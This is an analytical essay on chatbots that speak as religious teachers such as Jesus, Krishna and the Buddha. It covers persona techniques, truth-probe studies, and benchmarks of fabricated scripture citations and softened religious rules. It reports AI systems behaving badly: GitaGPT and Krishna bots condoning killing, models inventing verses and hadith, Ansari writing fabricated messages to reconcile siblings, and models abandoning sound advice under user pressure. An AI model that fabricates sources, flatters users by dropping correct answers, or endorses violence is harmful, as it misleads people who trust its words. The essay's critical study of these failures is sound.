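A single example teaches a model little when it has no larger stock of the writer's text to draw on. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models one writing sample from each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a new text in the same style. They measured the results with authorship software. Most of the models struggled to get close enough to pass as the same writer. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample. Copying counts against a model in a forensic study, but it may be the safest thing a simulated teacher can do, because a sentence copied from the Sermon on the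 Mount does appear in the Gospel.

### Fine-tuning on answers in character

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. The persona then no longer depends only on the prompt, because it is partly in the model's weights. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of Llama for each persona, using the same 300 questions with answers in character. The questions ranged from "Who are you?" to one about a smell that brings back memories, for which the Darwin persona's answer is the damp vegetation of the Brazilian forest. They also kept the system prompt. The score on the open questions rose to 86.8, and the model gave the right identity 98.4% of the time.

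Claude Sonnet 4 wrote those training answers from a prompt like the one above, and a related model did the grading. The score of 86.8 therefore shows that Llama came close to the way other language models portray Darwin, which may or may not match his books and letters.

Developers can fine-tune a model on a tradition's own texts, as the Kyoto team did with early Buddhist scriptures. This gives the model a real source to imitate. But scriptures contain few answers to questions about being laid off or getting divorced, so the model still has to compose most of its answers to modern users.

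### Character training

AI companies use character training to shape their assistants, and Maiya and colleagues published the first open version. The developer starts by writing about ten first-person statements that describe how the character thinks and behaves. A larger model receives these statements and answers a long list of questions in character, while the model in training answers the same questions in its usual way. Training then makes the in-character answers more likely and the usual answers less likely. Finally, in its new character, the model writes about itself and converses with a copy of itself, and the developer trains it on the resulting 12,000 texts.

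This changes how the model behaves by default. The trained models usually stayed in character when told to drop the role-play, and a model acting as judge mostly rated their replies more coherent than those of prompted characters. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, except for a persona designed to mislead people. All three models were small, so the results may not carry over exactly to the much larger ones behind most commercial products.

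Maiya and colleagues trained models to adopt manners and temperaments, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. The final step, in which the model writes about its own character and then learns from what it wrote, does no harm for these traits. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which isn't an error because the character is invented. If a developer trained a model to speak as the Buddha in the same way, it would write accounts of the Buddha's character that went beyond the description it was given, and would then learn from them as if they were evidence.

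### The model's internal marker of truth

When a model plays Darwin, its answers will state that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, as physicists of his day believed. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a persona changes only the model's output or also its internal representation of what is true. They used a truth probe, a simple formula that separates true statements from false ones using the thousands of intermediate numbers a model produces while processing a sentence. They fitted the formula to 800 true and 800 false statements. It gives any new statement a score, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

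The researchers then scored false claims that the person would have accepted. Fine-tuning raised the scores by only 0.05, and prompts and examples also had little effect. Character training raised them by 0.12. For comparison, the researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice, which is known to worsen a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Scores for false claims about historical atrocities, such as Holocaust denial, then rose by 0.28.

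The gap between the methods was larger in conversations. The researchers inserted one of the period's errors as the model's own statement and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models kept to the claim 14% of the time and the character-trained ones 62%. When the researchers asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim, the fine-tuned models reasoned from it about a third of the time and the character-trained ones 70%. Models often dropped the claim but stayed in the role, so a model playing Darwin would still sound like him while giving up something he believed.

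If religious teachings behave in the same way, a model lightly trained to speak as Krishna would keep his manner but drop his doctrine as soon as a user objected. The study cannot confirm this, because the researchers excluded religious claims from their test statements as unfalsifiable. With deeper training, the character-trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. That makes a Victorian character more convincing, but it could be dangerous in an ancient healer whom users ask about their symptoms.

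Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and they use the word "belief" only as shorthand. A probe's readings can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a similar probe to Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed a role-play in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of Indian tradition, and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma answered 78% of their questions about chakras correctly before the role-play and none correctly afterwards, when the probe scored the false answers as the factual ones. Its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%.

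Science fiction stories, which the model could treat as fiction from the start, shifted the readings much less. When the researchers added an exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier claims, the readings moved part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. This is reassuring about the model, but less so for users, because they hear only the role. The results also mean that the small shifts Sturgeon and colleagues found in short exchanges may understate the effect of an hour of devotional conversation.

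### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model passages to draw on without changing its persona or weights. Before the model answers, a program searches a chosen collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. An operator can combine retrieval with any of the four methods above.

In 2024 the National Gallery of Denmark used retrieval for a chatbot that spoke as the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. According to *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a study of museum chatbots, the gallery restricted the answers to sources it had selected to avoid spreading misinformation. As a result, the chatbot could not answer most questions visitors might ask, including what she loved or hated and what she thought of her contemporaries. A Danish critic complained of "polite and profoundly bland answers". The gallery had printed cards with questions the chatbot could answer,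 which made the conversation feel like browsing a list of frequently asked questions.

Religious operators have a harder choice because their users ask about layoffs and online dating, which no scripture mentions. The chatbot must either decline to answer or go beyond its sources. Jesus Interactive's source collection includes Bible commentaries, so if a search returns a commentator's sentence, the avatar may present it as the words of Jesus.

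### Whether people can spot the imitation

The best-known test with a philosopher is now mostly of historical interest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. Dennett answered ten questions, and participants tried to identify his answer to each among four from the model. Twenty-five experts on his work picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance and 80% predicted by the researchers. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Another 98 people, who were asked which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance.

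On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the machine's answers as Dennett's more often than they picked his own. Those answers sounded more like him to people who knew his work well, but only his own answers were certain to reflect what he thought.

Models have since become much better at imitating style, at least when developers fine-tune them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of American writing programmes compete with three AI models at imitating 50 celebrated authors. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, readers with the same training strongly preferred the human imitations. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, at a median cost of $81 an author, and the same readers judged the machine closer to the author's style in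 an estimated 74% of comparisons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. But the researchers had told both people and models what each passage should contain, so readers could compare style but could not judge whether a machine could work out what an author would think. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggests that this is harder than imitating style, since models may reproduce a writer's surface patterns while their choices of theme and rhetoric remain more limited.

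Experiments with private individuals have had similar results. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a chatbot that impersonates one of the researchers by drawing on ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the chatbot and the real person together, and picked the real one in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too close to chance to show that they could tell the two apart. They discussed invented emergencies, such as a baby elephant stranded on a skyscraper, so the experiment barely tested whether the chatbot shared the researcher's opinions.

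Language models have a poor record of reproducing individual people's opinions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues, who gave a language model more than 500 survey answers from each participant and compared its responses on other questions with the participant's own. The correlation averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning was better at capturing someone's everyday chat style, while retrieval did better on personal opinions. A developer can therefore make a model sound more like a person without making it more faithful to that person's views.

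### Teachers who left no writings

Dennett wrote many books and could answer the researchers' questions in person. Jesus and Socrates left no writings, and the Buddha's followers passed down his discourses from memory for centuries before writing them down. A developer who wants to imitate these teachers has only other people's reports of what they said, in languages most users cannot read.

Language models have processed far more text about revered moral teachers than the early reports of them contain. The four Gospels together are shorter than many novels, but the sermons and commentaries on them fill libraries. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that the weights of every current model encode popular articles and informal commentary on philosophy as well as the primary and secondary texts.

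Training on such a mixture makes a model more likely to reproduce whatever people repeat most. *If These Walls Could Talk* describes a 2022 test in which GPT-3 models of four sizes were asked what happens if you break a mirror. A mid-sized model answered that the mirror would shatter, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Newer models do much better on such questions, but they are still more likely to reproduce a saying that thousands of websites attribute to the Buddha than a discourse that hardly anyone quotes.

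When a prompt says little more than "You are Jesus", the resulting voice blends the ways later readers have translated, explained and used the teacher. This probably explains why one chatbot introduced itself as the second person of the Trinity. Deeper methods, such as fine-tuning and character training, let a developer choose among these later versions of the teacher, but the voice still depends on them. A model fine-tuned on a translation also learns the translator's English. To keep the voice consistent for novelists such as Han Kang and Haruki Murakami, Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same translator's work across each author's books. Character training requires someone to describe Jesus in about ten sentences, and a Jesuit's description would differ from a Baptist's.

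Nobody can repeat the Dennett experiment with such a teacher, because there is no original answer to compare with the machine's. Judges can compare the voice only with what they expect to hear, and later tradition has shaped those expectations too. Many English-speaking Christians know a Jesus who says "verily", the King James translators' word for the Greek *amēn*. An avatar that starts with "verily" will sound right to them whether its next sentence comes from the Gospel of John or from a Victorian sermon, and a careful modern translation of John may sound wrong.

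## Where the simulated teaching departs from the sources

A simulated teacher can depart from its sources by inventing a saying, quoting a real verse in the wrong place, or leaving out the part of a teaching that the user would dislike. The last two are harder to notice. Most of the good measurements date from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all of them are of ordinary assistants answering in their own voice. They may not apply to a chatbot that speaks as Krishna or Jesus, because a persona could make the same model more or less careful with scripture. But many simulated teachers run on models of this kind, so the results indicate where to look for problems.

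### Invented and altered sayings

A language model predicts quotations as it predicts any other text, so it can start a verse correctly and finish it wrongly. Repeated wording in a scripture makes this easier. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) reports that 1,030 of the Quran's 6,236 verses share their first four words with at least one other verse. Of these, 88 begin with "O you who believe". A model could plausibly start one such verse and finish with another, although the paper is about recognising recitation and did not test this.

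The best models now identify Quran verses almost perfectly in multiple-choice questions. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) reports scores of 26.6% for GPT-3.5, 72.5% for GPT-4o and 98.9% for GPT-5. But reproducing a verse is harder than picking it from a list, and a chatbot that quotes a verse to comfort someone has to reproduce it.

Models do much worse when they have to name their sources. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Islamic law, fabrication rates ranged from 24 to 64% when models had to attribute a legal opinion to its source. Rates averaged 50 to 70% on tasks that required the exact conditions of a rule, but were minimal when models reasoned about general legal maxims. If simulated teachers behave similarly, they will be more reliable on broad principles than on exact rules and citations.

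*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) points out that false support is hardest to notice when the conclusion is correct. It cites earlier work in which some models, mainly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Copilot often wrote "The Prophet said" without naming a source. This is a serious gap because Muslim scholars grade hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, by who passed them on, and they cannot grade a report they cannot find.

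Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) describes an answer about who may testify that cited verse 2:282 of the Quran but linked to 65:2. The checker rightly flagged the link, but it also labeled 65:2 unrelated because the verse deals with divorce. The verse also tells Muslims to call two just witnesses, so it is somewhat relevant to testimony.

Premier Christian News quotes Bobby Gruenewald, head of the Bible app YouVersion, as saying that the best model misquotes scripture at least 15% of the time and that some models do so as much as 60% of the time. He gave these figures in an interview and did not say how they were measured. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) counts altered punctuation as an error, and if Gruenewald does too, many of the misquotations may be trivial. A programmer's test from December 2024 had better results. According to Best of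 AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), large models recalled verses accurately in all six of the test's scenarios, while small ones mixed up translations or invented text. A typical mixture would be "one and only begotten Son" in John 3:16, which combines the wording of two English Bibles and misquotes both without changing what the verse teaches.

### The GitaGPT case

GitaGPT, the best-known case of drift, based its answers on a genuine text. Ali reports in *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* that Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old Google employee in Bengaluru, launched it in early February 2023. It ran on GPT-3, imitated Krishna's tone and greeted users with "What troubles you, my child?" Vineet described it as a weekend project. At least four more Gita chatbots soon followed.

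The technology site Rest of World tested five chatbots that speak as Krishna. According to Madhyamam's *AI chatbots don Lord Krishna, advise condoning violence*, three suggested that killing is acceptable when it is one's dharma, a word that covers duty, righteousness and moral order, and none had a filter for caste prejudice, misogyny or illegal advice. Accounts differ on how GitaGPT answered when asked whether killing is justified to protect dharma. Madhyamam reports that it said killing "should be the last resort". Atheist Republic's *Hindu AI Chatbots Justify Violence Using Religious Texts* says it answered yes without hesitation and supported this with a verse. Both may be right, since chatbots can answer the same question differently, but Atheist Republic was reporting at second hand.

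Ali put more than 120 prompts to the chatbots for The Quint and also received answers that condoned violence. Vineet's chatbot replied that disbelievers are "misguided and doomed to destruction". This is probably a loose version of verse 3:32, in which Krishna says that people who find fault with his teaching and refuse to follow it are lost, but "disbelievers" sounds more like a judgement on other religions.

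Vineet blamed the Gita's setting, telling Ali that it takes place on a battlefield, with cousins fighting each other and "a lot of bloodbath involved". He had not consulted any Hindu scholars. He also worried about his competitors, calling it "extremely dangerous" that so many bots were pretending to be Krishna, since anyone who put an ideology into one could manipulate people. Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, likewise held the scripture more responsible than the developer, saying that a bot will allow violence if the text it draws on does.

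This defence is only partly right. Krishna does tell Arjuna to fight, and argues that the soul cannot be killed. But Arjuna is a warrior in a declared war, and in the *Mahabharata*, the epic that contains the Gita, Krishna has already tried to negotiate peace. A chatbot that plays Krishna addresses every user as Arjuna, including people who are angry with a neighbour.

The book on which Vineet built GitaGPT also sets limits on the teaching. *Bhagavad-gita As It Is* is a translation with commentary by A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, who founded the Hare Krishna movement. In his note on verse 2:19, Prabhupada cites a Vedic command never to harm any creature and adds that killing without authority is abominable and punishable by law. Aaryaa Joshi, a researcher on the history of Hinduism, similarly told Ali that each verse has four parts and that nobody can take one part and claim that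 Hinduism allows killing. Vandana Poddar, who attends a weekly class on the Gita in Mumbai, said that "Interpretation is the backbone of this text" in a CBC News report that Pam (2023) reposted as *India's religious chatbots condone violence using the voice of god*.

Some of the answers cannot have come from scripture. Three of the five chatbots praised Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and criticised his opponent Rahul Gandhi. Those opinions must have come from the underlying general model, which Kasliwal said was hardly altered in most of the Gita bots.

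A Quran chatbot caused a similar scandal by advising users to kill polytheists, presumably based on verse 9:5. Verse 9:4 exempts polytheists who have kept their treaties, and verse 9:6 tells Muslims to protect any who ask for safety. The chatbot's makers paused the service, citing community feedback. Another chatbot, HadithGPT, also closed.

The Gita answers came from models that are long out of date. Tabla's *Many Are Turning to Faith-based Chatbots for Spiritual Guidance* describes a more recent, harmless exchange between GitaGPT and a 25-year-old in Rajasthan who had failed his banking exams again. The chatbot told him to focus on his actions and "let go of the worry for its fruit", a fair paraphrase of verse 2:47. But nobody appears to have published a test of the killing question on a current version, so it is unclear whether the fault is gone.

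### A genuine saying in the wrong place

Better models can still apply a real text too freely. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested eight systems on 140 dilemmas based on a thirteenth-century hadith collection by the scholar al-Nawawi. One was Ansari, an Islamic assistant that looks up religious texts before it answers. In one dilemma, a user wants to reconcile two estranged siblings by inventing affectionate messages from each to the other. Ansari found a genuine hadith that permits a kind untruth to make peace, told the user that the plan was "highly praised", and wrote the fake messages. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused and suggested truthful messages when tested without access to the hadith collection but with a one-page guide to good counsel that warned against inventing quotes.

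Kadous and Olsen gave Ansari's answer the lowest possible score. That may be too harsh, because the hadith does cover people who make peace in this way. But in al-Nawawi's own collection, a lie is allowed only if the truth would not achieve the same good, and ambiguous wording is preferred even then. Gemini's truthful messages suggest that the user did not need to lie. As in the Gita case, the quotation was accurate, but the answer left out its condition.

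### One school presented as the whole tradition

GitaGPT also gave users only one reading of the Gita, Prabhupada's. He belonged to a devotional school that worships Krishna as the supreme personal God, whereas Advaita Vedanta philosophers read the same verses as teaching that all reality is one. Vineet reasonably chose Prabhupada's version because he considered it better than other English translations, but his chatbot presented that reading as Krishna's own view.

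Developers of Christian apps make similar choices, and the general models they use add their own bias. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of four Bible apps, carried out for the Bible Society. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists ChatGPT as a fifth system. The researchers asked six questions, three on biblical theology and three on particular verses. *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (Creighton, 2026) reports that they disguised their location to avoid a Western bias. The answers still leaned towards conservative evangelical theology. According to Christian Today, the answers regularly presented one approach as definitive and seldom mentioned historical or sacramental readings. Six questions are too few to rank the apps, but a user would be unlikely to notice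 such omissions.

A larger test found this fault less often. In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) gave 14 models 120 Christian scenarios and checked for failures including "tradition-flattening", such as answering a Catholic's question as if all Christians were evangelicals. Among 2,198 answers given without special instructions, the judges marked 40 for claiming too much on behalf of a denomination and 62 for being unhelpfully generic. The true numbers may be higher, since the judges were language models. Chao also had GPT-5.4 play five theologians from different churches, and this panel gave lower scores in 92% of the comparisons, though it is a poor substitute for five real theologians.

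When Chao tried the obvious remedy of telling the model to compare perspectives, invented claims about sources became the most common failure, with 54 cases.

Models may also answer questions about some schools more accurately than others. In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fully correct answers to 31% of questions on the Hanafi school of Sunni law but only 17% on the Maliki school, the main school in North and West Africa. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 30% and 26%, though both models are now old.

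Sometimes a model has no single answer to give. To score advice to Protestants in *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) first had to find out what Protestants agree on. They wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had a language model answer each one from the authoritative texts of each of seven denominational families, from Lutheran to Pentecostal. The practical advice was the same on 78% of the questions. There was real disagreement on 16%, for example about oaths and the use of force. An assistant can tell the user that Baptists and Anglicans differ, but a chatbot speaking as Jesus would have to explain that his followers disagree about what he meant. Picking a side is easier, and simulated versions of Jesus already differ from one another on hell.

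### Binding rules that become options

FaithfulBench was designed mainly to measure whether advice upholds the user's own religion. Kadous and colleagues gave 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy, to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Two language models scored the answers against passages from each tradition's texts, with −1 for advice that ran against the tradition and +1 for advice that a wise companion within it would endorse.

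When users did not state their religion, the average was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. The Catholic and Muslim dilemmas more often called for a definite ruling. In one, a new employee has a weekly client call at the time of Friday prayers and plans to pray alone at his desk. Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a separate obligation, but then treated it as a preference by adding, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable".

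Kadous and colleagues attribute this to habits of secular counselling that models learn in training. The models treat the user's choice as the highest good and guilt as something to relieve, and they assume that a vow can be renegotiated. The explanation fits the examples, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of failed answers, with no independent coding. The models may also have done better on Buddhism because the researchers based those dilemmas on the *Dhammapada*, a collection of short verses largely about training the mind. The Buddhist monastic code, which has more than 200 rules for monks, might have produced a lower score.

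The models did much better with more context. A single line identifying the user as a practising believer raised the average score for Catholicism and Sunni Islam to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. This is the most relevant result for simulated teachers, because a prompt that names Jesus or Krishna also tells the model which religion is involved. It suggests that a model given only a teacher's name may soften a rule that it could state correctly.

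### Agreement with the user

Users often argue with advice they dislike, so the researchers added one objection to every conversation. In one case, a practising Catholic whose siblings favour assisted dying has to make medical decisions for their dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra first answered that the Church cannot approve of assisted dying, recommended palliative care and suggested calling a priest. The user then asked it to set the faith aside. Terra agreed and wrote that in secular ethics the father's own choice carries "very great weight". The score fell from +1 to −1.

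That verdict is debatable. The user had asked for a secular view, and Terra labelled its answer as secular, so it did not misreport Catholic teaching. A chatbot speaking as Jesus could not honestly make the same switch, because it would be presenting secular ethics as the teaching of Jesus. Overall, models that knew the user's religion and began with a correct answer gave up at least part of that answer in 17% of conversations.

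In JaleesBench, every system gave worse advice on average after the user objected, most of all when the user insisted or made a personal appeal. When the user instead cited a distorted religious ruling, the stronger models checked it and improved on their first answer. Access to Islamic texts did not help Ansari resist pressure. Its score fell by 0.60 when users insisted, almost exactly as much as the score of the general model it is built on.

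Questions about changing religion show a related pattern. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with a message from someone who had followed one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. Each model received a version of the message for all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

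Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion, whichever beliefs were involved, and the other models tended to encourage it. On average, the models favoured joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith over leaving them, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í was "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". But individual models differed greatly. Grok 4.20 discouraged people from becoming Buddhists, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it.

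Israelsen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because religions differ in how much they demand and how readily they accept newcomers. Equal treatment could also be inaccurate. Rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts at first, so a model that welcomed people into every religion with equal warmth would misrepresent Judaism. None of the models was playing a religious figure. A simulated rabbi or apostle might push harder in one direction, or might show the same preferences as the underlying model.

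### Leaving religion out

Assistants often answer moral questions without mentioning religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, on 150 questions about matters such as forgiveness, marriage and addiction. An answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader scored 1, and the average score was 0.084.

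This rate does not apply to questions in general, because the researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions and kept only the 150 where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The expectations were also modest, with an average rating close to "maybe". The scoring also raises doubts. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, which counted as an omission, though many believers would give the same figure. Another reply, to a user who regretted the past year's mistakes, scored zero although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". The results on grief are inconsistent, since it appears among both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring topics.

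The second example does show a real gap. The user received a seven-step plan for dealing with mistakes that didn't mention confession, repentance or absolution, which religions developed for this situation. A simulated Jesus is unlikely to leave God out. In JaleesBench, general models cited the Quran or hadith in about 2% of their first answers when nothing in the dilemma suggested Islam, but in 64 to 98% when they knew that the user was a practising Muslim. A persona is more likely to omit the obligation itself, even while quoting plenty of scripture.

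### One word and one answer

In Times Special's *Ask Krishna Anything?* (2023), Devdutt Pattanaik, who writes about Hindu mythology, tested GitaGPT by asking why Krishna calls Arjuna a *kliba* in chapter 2, verse 3. The Sanskrit word refers to a man who is not quite manly, and it can mean gay, transgender or a eunuch. Pattanaik likes to ask the same question of missionaries who sell the Gita on the roadside, and they usually change the subject.

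GitaGPT, answering as Krishna, said that Arjuna was behaving in a way unbecoming of a warrior. It then defined a *kliba* as someone not attracted to the opposite sex, which was "not a sin in itself" but could disrupt the natural order of society. OpenAI's chatbot denied that Krishna calls Arjuna a *kliba*. Pattanaik counted both answers as failures.

The test is less clear-cut than he suggests. In the verse, Krishna tells Arjuna not to give in to *klaibya*, a related noun meaning "unmanliness", because it does not suit him. OpenAI's denial was therefore defensible, though it should have included the noun. GitaGPT's answer used the question's wording and repeated, in the first person, an insult that is not quite in the text. Its remark about the natural order of society has no basis in the verse.

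Pattanaik then asked GitaGPT whether it is okay to be gay. He called the reply "reluctantly kind" but said it was not Krishna's. The table classifies each of the reply's four sentences, with the third split into its two claims, as quotation (the source's own words), paraphrase (the same point in other words), inference (a conclusion drawn from the source) or invention (a claim with no basis in the source).

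| Claim in the reply | Kind | Nearest basis in the Gita |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on each person's beliefs and values | Invention | None |
| It is important to live according to dharma | Paraphrase | 2:31 and 3:35, on following one's own duty |
| This means acting according to one's duty and station | Paraphrase | 18:41–47, on the duties of the social classes |
| It also means being true to oneself | Inference | 3:33 and 18:47, on acting according to one's nature |
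| Being gay is okay for anyone who believes it belongs to their dharma | Inference that depends on the first claim | None |

The reply contains no quotations, so a program that checks for false ones would find no errors. But the reply misstates the Gita, in which sincere belief does not settle what a person's dharma is. Arjuna begins by believing that it would be wrong to fight his relatives, and Krishna spends most of the poem persuading him that he is mistaken about his duty.

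The Gita does not discuss homosexuality, but GitaGPT gave Pattanaik two conflicting views on it in Krishna's voice, one disapproving and one permissive, depending on how he phrased the question. Advice may still be good when the text does not contain it. A Hindu who wanted to defend gay people could start from verse 9:29, where Krishna says that he is the same towards all beings. That would also be an inference, but readers could check the verse and judge the argument.

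### Preachers change the teaching too

These criticisms may seem to hold chatbots to a standard that no human teacher meets. Translators interpret, and preachers choose their texts. Gandhi read the Gita's battle as a struggle within each person, a bolder reinterpretation than most chatbots would produce. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society*, quotes the Bible Society's researchers as conceding that "there is no neutral theology or biblical interpretation". People also misquote. A Hindu priest told Ali that the *Mahabharata* calls non-violence the highest dharma and then says the same of violence in the service of dharma. The first half is in the epic, but the second, though widely quoted, does not seem to be.

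The objection is right that changing a teaching is not in itself a fault. A tradition that never reinterpreted its texts could not advise anyone about a situation its founders had not met. But when people change a teaching, readers can usually find out who did it and why. The law in Deuteronomy cancels debts every seventh year. According to the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, Hillel saw that people had stopped lending as the year approached, so he introduced a document that allowed creditors to collect. Because the Mishnah records this, later rabbis could argue about whether he had the authority to make the change. Prabhupada's book has his name on the cover and prints each verse separately from his commentary, so a reader can skip the commentary. GitaGPT gave its users verse and interpretation together, as Krishna's words.

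Hillel made a decision, but no one at Thinking Machines decided that Friday prayer is optional. Inkling's advice came from training that rewards helpful answers. The same tendency could affect thousands of conversations before anyone noticed, whereas a congregation would soon object to a preacher who said the same thing every Friday.

Developers can take responsibility for drift, and some have. The makers of the Quran chatbot withdrew it. Kadous and Olsen published Ansari's weakness under pressure, then added one instruction telling it not to retract sound advice just because a user was hurt or insistent. Its average score after an objection rose from +0.48 to +0.84. The fix was easy, and the reasons for it are public. But an operator could just as easily add a line telling a simulated teacher to give way, and users would see the teacher's answer change without learning why.

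## How a teacher's name changes the weight of the words

Salvian thought that readers value a text as highly as they value its author. If he was right, a false saying does more damage under the Buddha's name than under an ordinary assistant's. Psychologists began measuring this effect in the 1930s with the names of politicians and novelists. Later experiments used gurus, scientists and machines.

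### Agreement and meaning

In 1934 Irving Lorge asked 99 unemployed adults working for New York City's relief bureau to rate their agreement with 50 short quotations on politics and economics (Lorge and Curtiss, 1936). Each quotation came with two names, and participants had to pick the real author. Two weeks to a month later they rated the same quotations with only the true author's name, so anyone who had picked wrongly judged the same words under two names. Participants had also rated how much they respected each author's political opinions, which let Lorge compare changes in respect with changes in agreement.

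One quotation held that people with property and people without it "have ever formed two distinct classes". Three-quarters of the participants chose Karl Marx, but Lorge's answer was John Adams, the second American president. (James Madison wrote a very similar sentence in the *Federalist Papers*, so the "true" name may have been wrong too.)

Agreement tended to follow respect, but only moderately. Solomon Asch reanalysed the data in Psychological Review (1948). When participants rated the second author four points above the first on the five-point respect scale, the largest possible difference, their agreement rose by just under one point on average. When they rated the second author lower, agreement fell by 0.3 points at most. Opinions also changed independently of the names, since about half the ratings changed even when a participant respected both authors equally.

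Lorge concluded that respect for an author raises agreement regardless of a statement's merit. Asch replied that the name changes what readers think the statement means. He showed students a passage declaring that the old, unregulated capitalism was gone forever, and asked them to explain it in their own words. Some saw it under the name of Harry Bridges, a union leader, and took it as an account of what workers had won and meant to defend. Others saw the name of the real author, Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, and read it as a businessman's case for a more enlightened capitalism. Six of the 35 students who saw Johnston's name doubted that he had written the passage, while none of those who saw Bridges's name doubted that it was his.

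Asch also suspected that a name matters most when a statement is vague. In Lorge's data, agreement with a passage by Marx on whether workers might reach their goals peacefully depended strongly on the supposed author, with a correlation of 0.71. For a fierce attack on the "small parasitic capitalistic class", the correlation was 0.01, presumably because its meaning was clear. But Asch compared only six of the 50 quotations, chosen from the two extremes. Agreement also shifted considerably for one quotation that is hardly vague, which likens capital to a greedy farmer who exhausts the soil.

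A simulated teacher could produce both effects. If an ordinary assistant tells a worried employee not to be anxious about anything, she may take it as a tip for coping with stress. If the same words appear under the name of Jesus, she may take them as a promise that God will provide. Lorge's effect would make her agree with the sentence more readily, and Asch's would change what she understood it to mean. A developer who checked the reply without the name would miss the second effect.

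Asch thought his students were behaving sensibly, since a speaker's known views are good evidence of what he means. But the students who saw Bridges' name misunderstood the passage, even though they reasoned as well as the others, because Bridges had not written it. People make the same reasonable mistake when they use what they know about Jesus to interpret a chatbot's sentence.

A change in ratings may also overstate how much people changed their minds. In *An Experimental Study of Stereotypes* (1935), Muzafer Sherif had students rank 16 short prose passages under the names of well-known authors, though Robert Louis Stevenson had written them all. Students tended to rank a passage higher if they admired its supposed author, with average correlations between 0.30 and 0.53. Asch pointed out that the passages hardly differed in quality, and conjectured that students who had to rank them used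 the names to guess what the experimenter wanted. The same concern applies to any experiment in which people rate something they have no other way to judge.

### Obscure words from admired people

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) argues that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", although obscurity usually counts against a writer. Readers who trust an author assume that a baffling sentence has a point and blame themselves for missing it. Sperber adds that this overvaluation can escalate among many readers, because each admirer's praise gives the next reader another reason to expect depth. The centuries of commentary on Pseudo-Dionysius may be a partial example.

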